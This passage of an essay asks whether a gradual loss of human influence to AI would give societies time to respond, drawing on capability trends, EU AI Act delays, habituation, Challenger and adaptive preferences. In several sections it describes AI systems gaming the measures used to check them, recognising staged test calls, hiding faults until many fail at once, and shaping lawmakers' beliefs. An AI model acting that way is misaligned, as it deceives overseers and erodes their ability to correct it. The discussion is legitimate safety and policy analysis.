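At that rate, the horizon would double 20 times during a six-year delay, growing about a millionfold, to tasks that would take a person some 20,000 years. It is hard to say what such a task would be. The calculation mainly shows that putting a capability trend into the formula is not a sound way to estimate harm.

The trend has caveats. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". A computer can mark most of the tasks, and models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of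 the results useful. Comparisons over time also rest on fairly few models. In an earlier revision, METR (2026) produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

AI's performance on real work looks much less impressive. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside AI companies to estimate the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's chart at the same success rate gives lengths 41 times greater for Google and 33 times greater for OpenAI. Performance on real work is improving too, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose from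 23% to 46% between March and October. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

Businesses are adopting AI more slowly than its capabilities are growing. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms using AI recently rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that growth rate, it would double in a little over two years. The survey counts a firm that drafts an occasional email with a chatbot the same as one that has handed its purchasing to AI, so it is a poor measure of how much control people have given up.

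Capabilities spread quickly between developers. In late 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about a year behind the best closed ones. A year later, using a different measure, it estimated the gap at about three months.

The law is slower than all of these. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had not covered. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans began to apply six months later. Its main duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. If the new dates hold, the main duties will first apply six years and eight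 months after the proposal.

The 16-month postponement alone would let a harm grow to about 2.5 times its size if it doubled every year, 1.6 times if it doubled every two years, and only 1.1 times if it doubled every ten. But the EU began work before most of the harms it had in mind were common, and much of the delay may therefore have done little harm. Lawmakers can also use extra time to write better rules, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

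### How each side reads the figures

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most weight on adoption. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They compare AI with electricity, which barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people.

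Adoption is the right measure of the pace of gradual AI failure, because people lose influence when others hand decisions to AI, not when a model passes a harder test. But even if AI spreads as slowly as electricity, which took about forty years, a society could still respond too late. The United States took about that long to make its cars substantially safer.

AI might also spread faster than electricity did. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs, and AI can do some of the work of reorganising a business around it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and says that people took up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor question that comparison because a computer was expensive and many people use AI only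 a little. Their objection is fair, but heavy use can grow quickly too. The median researcher at OpenAI, though not a typical user, used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September.

People who expect rapid change put more weight on signs that AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

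The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with little need for people, less than a year away. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* quotes Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, as very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. If he is right, the failure would happen too quickly for any legislature to respond.

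This evidence warrants caution because METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

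Even if the pace of AI research really doubled, hospitals and ministries would not hand over their decisions twice as fast. But faster research would make it riskier to plan around a constant doubling time. A government that bases its timetable on the past two years' adoption figures has no protection if adoption speeds up halfway through.

### How many years "gradual" means

"Gradual" can suggest more time than the people who use the word intend. Mowshowitz, who agrees with the thesis of gradual disempowerment, stresses in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and that "in terms of years we're not talking that many of them". He reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks it could happen over perhaps five to ten years. The EU AI Act's timetable would take up most of that period.

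The time available may be shorter still. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher better known as Davidad, separates the point at which people can no longer recover control from the point at which they die out. Mowshowitz quotes his estimates as one to five years for the first and ten to twenty for the second. These are personal guesses, not derived from a model. But the distinction matters whatever the numbers are, because societies have to respond before the first point, and a 20-year decline could leave them only five years to do so.

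### Adaptation buffers

Societies that respond slowly can compensate by starting before the harm begins. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, develops this idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), where she uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available.

Toner is writing about misuse, such as AI that could help a novice attack a power grid. The first model able to do this might be very expensive to train, and its developer could keep it private. But the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. She says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Governments that tried to stop the spread permanently would have to monitor more and more people, and their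 efforts would become less effective. She would prefer that they use the interval to prepare, for instance by helping power companies improve their security.

If people start work *B* years before the harm begins, the delay in the formula falls from *L* to *L* − *B*. With a six-year response and a harm that doubles every two years, starting two years early halves the growth, from eightfold to fourfold. If the harm doubles every year, the same head start cuts the growth from 64-fold to 16-fold. Starting six years early would prevent the growth.

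Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can wait before releasing open versions of their best models, and researchers can get better at forecasting which capabilities are coming. She doesn't claim this will always be enough, because someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would not be optimistic about society's chances of adapting.

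She also says that her argument does not cover AI takeover, because people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than they are. Her argument also applies poorly to slow failure. A terrorist group probably has to wait until a capability is cheap, but a large company or a government can buy the most advanced AI as soon as it is on sale. The haulage company could replace its drivers while society is still supposed to be preparing. And hardly anyone would see software that is slightly cheaper than a clerk as a dangerous capability to prepare for.

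### When a slow build-up ends suddenly

The formula assumes that the harm people notice grows along with the danger. This assumption is false for Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which behave well until many fail at once. Christiano expects people to understand this danger in general terms but struggle to judge its size, so they may not agree on an expensive response until something goes visibly wrong. He adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never experience a medium-sized one.

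A sensible response to an AI failure can look like successful adaptation and still leave faults that are harder to see. Suppose an automated company defrauds its customers, investigators find the fault, and developers try to remove it from similar systems. If they remove only the behaviour that revealed the fault, the remaining systems will fail less visibly, and businesses will trust them with more. American foresters made a comparable mistake for much of the twentieth century by putting out small fires so effectively that dead wood built up and fed much larger ones.

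The formula also shows how early a response has to begin. If dependence on AI doubles every two years and a response takes six, the response has to begin when dependence is at an eighth of the level at which a collapse becomes possible. If dependence doubles every year, the same response has to begin at one sixty-fourth of that level, or under 2%, when there may be very little to see. If dependence doubles every ten years, the response can wait until dependence reaches about two thirds of that level.

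Bengio and colleagues call a closely related problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society unprotected. The dilemma is worst for harms that grow quickly but become apparent late.

Small failures can still be useful warnings if somebody collects them. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses that pilots report, without having to wait for a crash. Bernardi and colleagues similarly recommend shared reporting of AI incidents, so that institutions can piece together patterns that none of them would see alone. Its success depends on whether repairs remove the cause of the failures and whether people take a pattern of minor incidents seriously. Christiano's worry also allows for larger warnings, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably one.

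### Measuring the capacity to respond

Researchers measure AI's progress in great detail but have only recently begun to measure how well societies could respond to it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring countries on three things. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as how heavily a country relies on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps a country through the immediate aftermath of a shock, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists.

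A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, found some apparent weaknesses, for example in stockpiles for health emergencies. It could not establish whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined what "enough" would be. Up-to-date figures were often hard to find. The trial covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, which are sudden shocks. To assess a country's readiness for slow failure, researchers would need other indicators, such as how many public services could still run if officials switched off their AI.

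There is also hardly any concrete research on how well measures to build resilience against AI risks work, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of these measures are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated. Funding is growing from a low base. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded grants worth up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, and Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion is far larger, but it also covers causes other than resilience. For comparison, pledges for OpenAI's Stargate project alone total $500 billion for AI infrastructure over four years.

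A country could score well on Gandhi and colleagues' framework and still respond slowly, because the scores describe its resources at one moment, not how long it takes to use them. Governments could measure response time more directly by recording when officials first learned of each AI-related harm, when they agreed on a remedy and when the remedy began to work. After a few dozen cases, they would have a rough value for L, which is now mostly guesswork.

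## Whether a slow decline would be noticed

The time a society takes to respond to a harm includes the years before anyone notices it, and in a slow decline those years could be most of the total. The argument that slowness gives societies time to adapt assumes that extra time gives people more chances to notice. One reply is that slow change also alarms people less, so they are less likely to look for a problem. *Habituation* is the weakening of a reaction to something that persists or grows slowly. If it is strong enough, people might miss a decline over 30 years that they would have noticed over ten.

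The usual illustration of an unnoticed decline is a false story about a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in a slowly warming pot until it cooks. A healthy frog tries to leave once the water gets uncomfortable. When the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz tried the experiment in 1869, only the frogs whose brains he had removed stayed. UC Davis, whose researchers have used the story to describe how people react to a warming climate, calls it "scientifically inaccurate". There is some evidence, though, that people behave like the frog in the story.

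### How alarm fades

In the town with the automated police system, a resident may be furious the first time her call goes unanswered. By the twentieth time she hardly reacts, though she remembers that someone used to answer. Her neighbour compares this year's service with that of the past few years, which was nearly as bad, so he doesn't think anything has changed.

The police department can also get used to the decline. Suppose its rules require it to answer 95% of calls. One month it answers 93% and nothing terrible happens, so managers decide that 93% is safe and compare the next bad month with that figure. In *System Effects*, Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied NASA, calls this the *normalization of deviance*. An organisation accepts small departures from its own rules because none has yet led to disaster, and each one it accepts becomes the standard for judging the next.

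The neighbour's moving standard is the most direct problem for the argument from slowness. Suppose the share of complaints that a human being handles falls steadily from 90% to 30%, and that people always compare the present with five years ago. Once the decline has lasted five years,

noticed change = change per year × 5

If the whole fall takes ten years, the share drops by six points a year and people notice a change of 30 points. If it takes 30 years, the share drops by two points a year and they notice a change of ten. The change they notice stays at ten points for the rest of the decline, so the extra years do not make the loss more obvious. If the share also varies by ten points from year to year, they may not see a trend at all. Real memories are less regular than this, and older residents may remember when the police came at once, but they would have to persuade younger ones who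 never saw it.

### Unusual weather

Tweets about the weather are some of the best evidence that people's standards change. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, took 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and picked out those with weather words. For each county and each week of the year, they compared the temperature with the local average for 1981–1990. Some places had warmed since then and others had cooled, so the researchers could test whether people reacted less to an unusual temperature after recently experiencing similar ones.

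People tweeted more about the weather during an unusually cold week in a cold season, but this increase disappeared where the same week had been unusually cold for more than about five years in a row. The pattern fits people judging what is normal by the weather of two to eight years ago, with most weight on the more recent part of that period. Comment on unusual humid heat seemed to fade even faster, though the estimates for heat were less precise.

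Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped remarking on unusual weather because they no longer minded it, perhaps after buying warmer coats. They measured how positive or negative people's language was in tweets that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat both made the language more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather still made people unhappy after they had stopped remarking on it.

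Moore and colleagues then applied the moving standard to 40 simulations of a century of high greenhouse gas emissions. In these simulations, the country becomes much hotter than it was in 1981–2010, but the average year is only slightly warm compared with what people would have got used to, and about a quarter of years seem colder than expected.

This is good evidence that expectations adjust quickly, but weaker evidence that people would fail to notice climate change. Somebody can be bored of discussing the heat and still know that summers are hotter than they were. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study does not establish that commenting less on temperatures changes what people believe about the climate, which also depends on their politics and on how much they think scientists agree. Moore and colleagues add that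 storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures. A slow AI failure might produce a few events as striking as a flood, but most of it would be gradual, like a change in average temperature.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that a test in 1977 had shown the joint opening under pressure when it should have closed. Gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981, on the second shuttle mission. The designers had not expected gas to touch the rings, but NASA and its contractor responded by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

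Vaughan explains how competent engineers could do this. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed part of how the shuttle worked. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives an example from January 1985, when a shuttle took off after three exceptionally cold nights and gas leaked past the first ring and reached the second. Engineers judged that Florida was unlikely to be so cold again and did not hurry to test how the rings behaved in the cold. A year later, on the eve of Challenger's launch, it was cold again, and they had no test results to show their managers.

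Vaughan considers almost exactly the argument from slowness, that a danger building up over years gives people a greater opportunity to step in, and writes, "But that did not happen." It did not happen with Columbia either, even though an inquiry and 17 years of reforms had followed the earlier accident. Foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the vehicle for years before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's record of past flights to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger problem. Vaughan wrote most of the chapter containing that comparison, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the board's agreement with her is not independent support.

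NASA grounded the shuttles, sometimes for months, when it found a fault that could clearly destroy one, such as bad wiring. But the Challenger and Columbia accidents show that years of warnings can fail to prevent a disaster when each one looks minor, as most steps in a gradual loss of human influence would. These accidents are also a biased sample, because nobody holds a public inquiry into an organisation that caught its small departures from safe practice in time.

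### People who check AI's work

People who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, may already be overlooking a decline in their own checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users described checking an agent's work less carefully when the stakes seemed low, when they were short of time, or when they trusted it. Some did this deliberately to save effort for other things, but the same person could skip checks without noticing in another situation.

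One user said that an AI's reference to an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it". This is encouraging because it suggests that a mistake can restore people's vigilance, but a system that rarely makes obvious mistakes will rarely have that effect. Since these are people's own accounts of their habits, they cannot establish how fast vigilance fades over months of use.

Employers could measure whether the people who review an AI's decisions are becoming less careful. Suppose an official who approves benefits decisions spent ten minutes on each one in January and spends two minutes in December, while approving the same share. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats this pattern as a possible sign that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. The AI may instead have got better at presenting its cases, but an employer can find out by planting errors and counting how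 many the official misses. Remedies include breaks, retraining, and moving people between tasks, which seem practical for a single office. But they depend on the employer wanting to know whether reviewers are paying attention, and an agency that chose the system to save money may not.

### What records can show

Societies can check records instead of relying on memory. In the example of the complaints, a person who compares each year with five years earlier notices a loss of ten points, but anyone who looks up the original figure sees the whole loss of 60. Climate Central (2019) made this kind of comparison for the American winter that had just ended. It calculated that in 159 of 239 places, people who judged by recent years would have perceived more cold weeks than the long-term record supported.

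Official statistics have exposed slow harms that almost nobody had noticed. In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that death rates among middle-aged white Americans had been rising since the late 1990s, after decades of decline. Their figures came from ordinary public records, and newspapers covered the finding widely. Comparisons between countries can also expose such harms. Many Germans believed that their schools were among the best in the world until 2001, when results from the first PISA tests of 15-year-olds put Germany below average in reading, maths and science. The results led to national standards and other reforms.

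This is a strong reply to the habituation argument, and it probably defeats the claim that a slow decline would be invisible merely because it was slow. It is less informative about how soon people would notice. The American death rates had been rising for about 15 years before the finding became widely known, even though the records were available throughout. Comparison also works only if some country has done something different. If every rich country hands decisions to AI at about the same rate, none of them will stand out.

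Someone also has to pay attention to the figures. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that visible crises will keep drawing money and skilled analysts away from slow structural problems until institutions can no longer study those problems at all. In Sahoo's simulations, this loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These numbers come from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real governments. But the worry is reasonable, since an agency that spends every year on emergencies has few people left to look at trends.

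### Showing the same trend differently

How researchers present a trend also affects how seriously people take it. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town where people skated on the lake in winter. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over 80 years. The others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both graphs.

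People who saw the temperatures gave the effect of climate change on the town an average rating of 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, and people who saw the lake gave it 7.5. The difference was about as large (6.7 against 7.8) when the researchers used records from five real lakes. It also remained when they drew a line through the temperatures to make the trend obvious.

A further experiment with 398 people suggests why. None of the graphs contained a sudden change, but 73% of those who saw the lake data thought there was one, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Temperatures vary so much from year to year that a slow rise is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. When a lake freezes most winters and then hardly ever does, people tend to see a point at which the old climate ended. The yes-or-no graph therefore alarms people partly because they see a sudden change that isn't there,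 which is a slight drawback for a government that wants the public to trust its figures.

The effect is moderate, and even the temperature graph produced an average rating well above the middle of the scale. Seeing 80 years of data at once may matter more than the choice of graph. Liu and colleagues note that their participants saw everything in one sitting, whereas people live through a real change year by year. They also note that the study did not test whether anyone would act.

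The Challenger inquiry shows how the presentation of data could have mattered a great deal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident plotted launch temperatures twice, once for the flights with O-ring damage and once for all flights. The first plot has no clear pattern, but the second clearly shows that the coldest launches all had damage and most of the warmer ones had none.

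Governments could use yes-or-no measures for the loss of human influence too. An average waiting time for appeals can rise slowly for decades without causing much concern. A yearly report could show, for each service, whether a citizen can get a human official to overturn an automated decision. Changes from yes to no would be harder to ignore than a slowly rising average.

### When good readings stop being evidence

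All these remedies depend on the figures still tracking what people care about. In Christiano's scenario they may not, because the AI systems are trained to improve the figures themselves.

Bayes' rule shows how a fall in reported crime can stop being evidence that a town is getting safer. Suppose reported crime falls in 80% of years when the town is getting safer and in 20% of years when it is not. A fall is then four times as likely if the town is getting safer, so it multiplies the odds that the town is getting safer by four. Now suppose the council installs its automated system, and the figure falls in 98% of years whether or not the town is getting safer. A fall now multiplies the odds by one, so the council learns nothing from it about whether the town is getting safer.

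A council that doesn't realise this will keep treating each good year as separate evidence and multiplying the odds by four. If it starts with even odds, after three good years it will believe the odds are 64 to 1 that the town is safer, when they are still even. Extra time makes this mistake worse, because each year of good figures adds to the council's false confidence.

*What failure looks like* extends the problem to whole countries, where looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals that AI systems pursue. Comparing countries would then be misleading, since a country that held back from using AI might look like the one in trouble. Christiano also expects AI systems that help make laws to produce increasingly convincing stories about where the world is heading, which would affect the journalists and voters who are supposed to question the figures.

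The obvious precaution is to keep some measures away from the systems they check. The council could hire people to report staged burglaries and record what happened, without ever using the results to train the police system. This would work for a while, perhaps for a long time if the calls were varied enough. But once officials begin to replace or adjust the system according to the results, it has to do well on the staged calls too, and it might learn to recognise them, as payment processors for spammers learned to recognise investigators' test purchases. Old records are safer. The lead industry could fund studies of workers' blood, but it could not alter the ice that Patterson collected in Greenland.

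In Kulveit and colleagues' version of slow failure, people could lose influence while all the figures remained accurate, because incomes and crime rates were never meant to measure influence. Measuring influence directly would be much easier than getting an accurate reading from a system that manipulates its own score, but someone has to start while people's influence still seems too obvious to record.

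## Whether people would still count it as a harm

The argument from slowness depends on people judging the decline in their influence to be a harm, and their idea of what counts as a harm can change while the decline goes on. Suppose a town's records showed that residents' objections used to change the council's decisions but no longer did. Residents might read the records, believe them and not mind. Habituation makes a loss harder to notice, but people can also stop wanting something they know they have lost.

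### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes he can't reach and says they are too green. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fox to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form when restricted options lead them to want only what is available.

In the chapter *Sour grapes*, Elster concludes that the fox's preference can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster was arguing against utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. On their view, the fox loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him, because he thinks they are sour.

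Richard Holton's preface to a later edition separates two difficulties. The first is that if people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would eventually satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not help anyone choose between policies. The second is that even a contented fox would have been better off with the grapes. The first difficulty is especially awkward when an AI system fails slowly, because a council that judged the system by residents' approval might only have to wait for their wants to adapt.

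### Compromise, learning and character planning

A resident who comes to like an AI-run council may, unlike the fox, have compromised, accepting less influence in return for lower taxes. She would then still value influence as much as before, and would take it back if she could keep the lower taxes.

Someone whose preferences change when her options shrink may also have learned something. When a strike closed parts of the London Underground in February 2014, many commuters had to find another route. Economists who studied their travel records estimated that about one in 20 kept to the new route after the strike, apparently because it suited them better. Losing options for two days changed their preferences, but only because they learned something true. Learning can be hard to tell from habit, though. Mongin (1991) gives the example of a farmer who has worked in the city and returns nostalgically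 to the countryside. He may know which life is better for him, or he may prefer the one he grew up with out of habit.

Finally, she may have decided to change what she wants, as Stoics and Buddhists train themselves to do. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it in principle, though he thinks what it can achieve is limited. The fox makes no such decision, because his preference changes without his knowing it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, treats this as the central difference. An adaptive preference has a cause that the person cannot be aware of while it works, so she hasn't decided on it for herself. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, instead looks at whether the person's preferences still fit together. The fox presumably still likes ripe grapes in general but makes an exception of the bunch he can't reach.

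Mongin notes that people may restrict their own options on purpose and then adapt to the restriction without meaning to. For example, a town could vote freely to hand its decisions to an AI system. If its residents were happy with the system ten years later, that would not show that they had voted wisely, because they might have been happy with whatever they had chosen.

### Deprived people who say they are content

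The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5% of the widows did, though they were probably in worse health. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes badly malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who did not complain about lacking reliable clean water. After a government programme taught them what they could expect, they began to demand water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Their discontent rose as their prospects improved. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, people often cite adaptive preferences as a reason not to measure wellbeing by happiness.

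Elster makes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution. Mongin describes three possible societies in this example: the one before industry, the industrial one people got, and a fairer industrial one they could only imagine. Imagining the fairer society made people think less of their own. Elster suggests that they had still become more autonomous, so growing discontent can be a sign of progress.

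Mongin objects that Elster has to assume people can rate a society that nobody has lived in. Comparing satisfaction before and after a change has obvious faults, but it needs much less information. Elster's difficulty would also arise in a survey that asked people born into an AI-run country how much they would value running it themselves.

Elster objects that adaptive preferences are not autonomous. Serene Khader, who writes about women in poor countries, thinks this misdescribes many of the people it is supposed to help. A woman who eats less so that her husband can eat more may be making a shrewd bargain given her few options. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader therefore defines worrying preferences by flourishing rather than autonomy. They conflict with a person's basic flourishing and were formed in conditions that were bad for it, and the person would probably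 give them up if conditions improved and they had a chance to think them over.

Khader's definition clearly covers the women in Andhra Pradesh, but it may not cover people in a slow AI failure, who might be healthy, well housed and never bored. Their contentment would count as adaptive in her sense only if basic flourishing includes some share in running one's society. Nussbaum includes control over one's political environment among the central human capabilities, but many people who never vote seem to live well.

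### Why contentment can deserve respect

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, wherever it came from. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she loves the game, and anyone who stopped her playing would harm her.

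*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Bruckner that people sometimes change the meaning of the reasons they give. A resident might have valued the old council because it gave her "a say", meaning her objections could change a decision, and now like the AI system because it gives her "a say", meaning it answers her emails within a minute. She could endorse this preference on reflection without noticing that the meaning had changed. A survey that asked whether residents had a say in local decisions would not detect the change either.

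Breakey defends only some adaptive preferences. The Stoics and Epicureans taught that wanting what you can't have makes you miserable, so it is often wise to stop wanting it. The fox goes further and falsely believes that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Other people scorn what they can't have but still want it, and if the job or the lover becomes available, they soon admit that they wanted it all along. Breakey thinks that people who have wisely given up a desire should be able to live by their new preferences, but he is wary of giving those preferences certain roles in politics. That seems right for the town. A resident who has made her peace with having no influence may be happier for it, but her happiness gives the council no reason to leave her without influence.

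The idea of adaptive preferences is also easy to abuse. Many disabled people say that they value their lives as they are and would not choose a cure, and others often dismiss this as adaptation. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes objects that the dismissal assumes disability makes a life worse, which is the point in dispute. By the same reasoning, someone who disapproved of homosexuality could dismiss the testimony of happy gay couples.

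Critics of AI could easily make this mistake. If they treat every complaint about an AI-run council as clear-sighted and every sign of contentment as adaptation, no evidence could prove them wrong, and they will feel entitled to overrule the people they claim to be protecting. Anyone who says a population has adapted to a harm needs evidence other than its contentment.

### How far life satisfaction recovers

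People recover from many misfortunes, at least according to what they tell surveys. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) used 20 years of annual interviews with Germans to track their life satisfaction before and after major events. The results were consistent with a complete recovery from divorce and the death of a spouse, but men who stayed unemployed showed little sign of adapting. An earlier study of over 24,000 Germans, led by Richard Lucas, found that people who had been out of work were on average still less satisfied than before, even after they found another job.

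Long-term disability is another partial exception. In 2007 Lucas reported on 951 people in Germany and Britain who became disabled during long-running national surveys. Depending on the group, their average life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations and hardly recovered over the following years. A fall of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of the population to roughly the bottom sixth. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) also used the British survey but found more recovery, about half of the initial fall for moderate disability and about 30% for severe disability. Neither result contradicts Barnes, because averages are weak evidence of how any one person judges her own life, and some of the fall may come from lost income or from how other people behave.

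Adaptation is common but has limits. The argument from slowness would be stronger if people couldn't get used to losing influence over their society. Breakey suggests that people do not adapt to widespread powerlessness as they do to other grim circumstances. Instead they become resigned, which means they stay unhappy but no longer see any point in acting.

But Breakey is describing people who can do nothing to improve their own lives, and someone could lose all political influence and still choose her job, friends and holidays. The evidence on whether political influence itself makes people more satisfied is mixed. Frey and Stutzer (2000) surveyed over 6,000 residents of Switzerland, where some cantons hold many more referendums than others. Citizens were more satisfied in cantons with more direct democracy, and the difference was smaller for foreigners, who could not vote. But Dorn and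 colleagues (2008) found no robust connection in newer Swiss data after accounting for differences in language and culture. Perhaps a slow loss of political influence would barely affect life satisfaction to begin with, in which case the surveys would show little decline even if people had not adapted.

### A town that comes to like its AI system

Suppose a town council hands most of its decisions to an AI system, from road repairs to planning permission. Before the change, 60% of residents approve of how the town is run. A year later only 45% do, but after ten years approval is back at 60%. The approval figures would be the same whether the council had fixed what people disliked, for example by letting residents overturn the system's decisions, or residents had stopped wanting a say. In the first case the town has adapted against the harm, while in the second its residents have adapted to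 it.

Approval can even recover without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 45% of the residents who remember the old council still approve, along with 75% of those who have moved in or grown up since. Once the two groups are the same size, overall approval is

(45% + 75%) ÷ 2 = 60%

By the end of a 30-year decline, about half of all adults would have come of age after it began. This is one way extra time can make correction harder, because the people who know what they have lost become a minority.

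Other evidence could help to separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If the council fixed the problem | If residents adapted to it |
|---|---|---|
| Residents get the old arrangement back for a trial period | Most choose to return to the AI system | Many want to keep the old arrangement |
| People arrive from towns that humans still run | They approve about as much as the locals | Things that locals accept surprise or annoy them |
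| Residents learn how their preference may have formed | Their approval hardly changes | Their approval weakens |
| Researchers count how often residents' objections change a decision | The number recovers along with approval | The number stays low while approval recovers |

Stockholm ran something close to the trial period when it introduced a charge for driving into the city centre. Most residents opposed the charge beforehand. During a trial of about seven months in 2006, traffic across the charging boundary fell by about a fifth. The city stopped charging at the end of July, and in September residents voted narrowly to bring the charge back. They had just lived both with and without it, and the traffic counts supported their new opinion, so it is hard to explain their change of mind as making the best of something they couldn't avoid.

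A trial like this would reveal people who were hiding a desire for influence, but not people who had lost it, because they might prefer the AI system even with a free choice. Residents might also reject the old arrangement because nobody remembered how to run it well. Asking them how their preferences formed is worthwhile, but people are often wrong about why they want things.

The independent count is the most useful evidence, because it doesn't depend on what anybody prefers. If residents' objections used to change 12 of every 20 disputed decisions and now change two, the residents have lost influence, however they feel about it. The count can't show that they should mind. They may have learned that the system decides better than they did, or have knowingly traded influence for good roads. But if the count stayed low and approval also dropped during a trial of the old arrangement, it would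 be reasonable to conclude they had adapted to the loss.

### Who decides what people want

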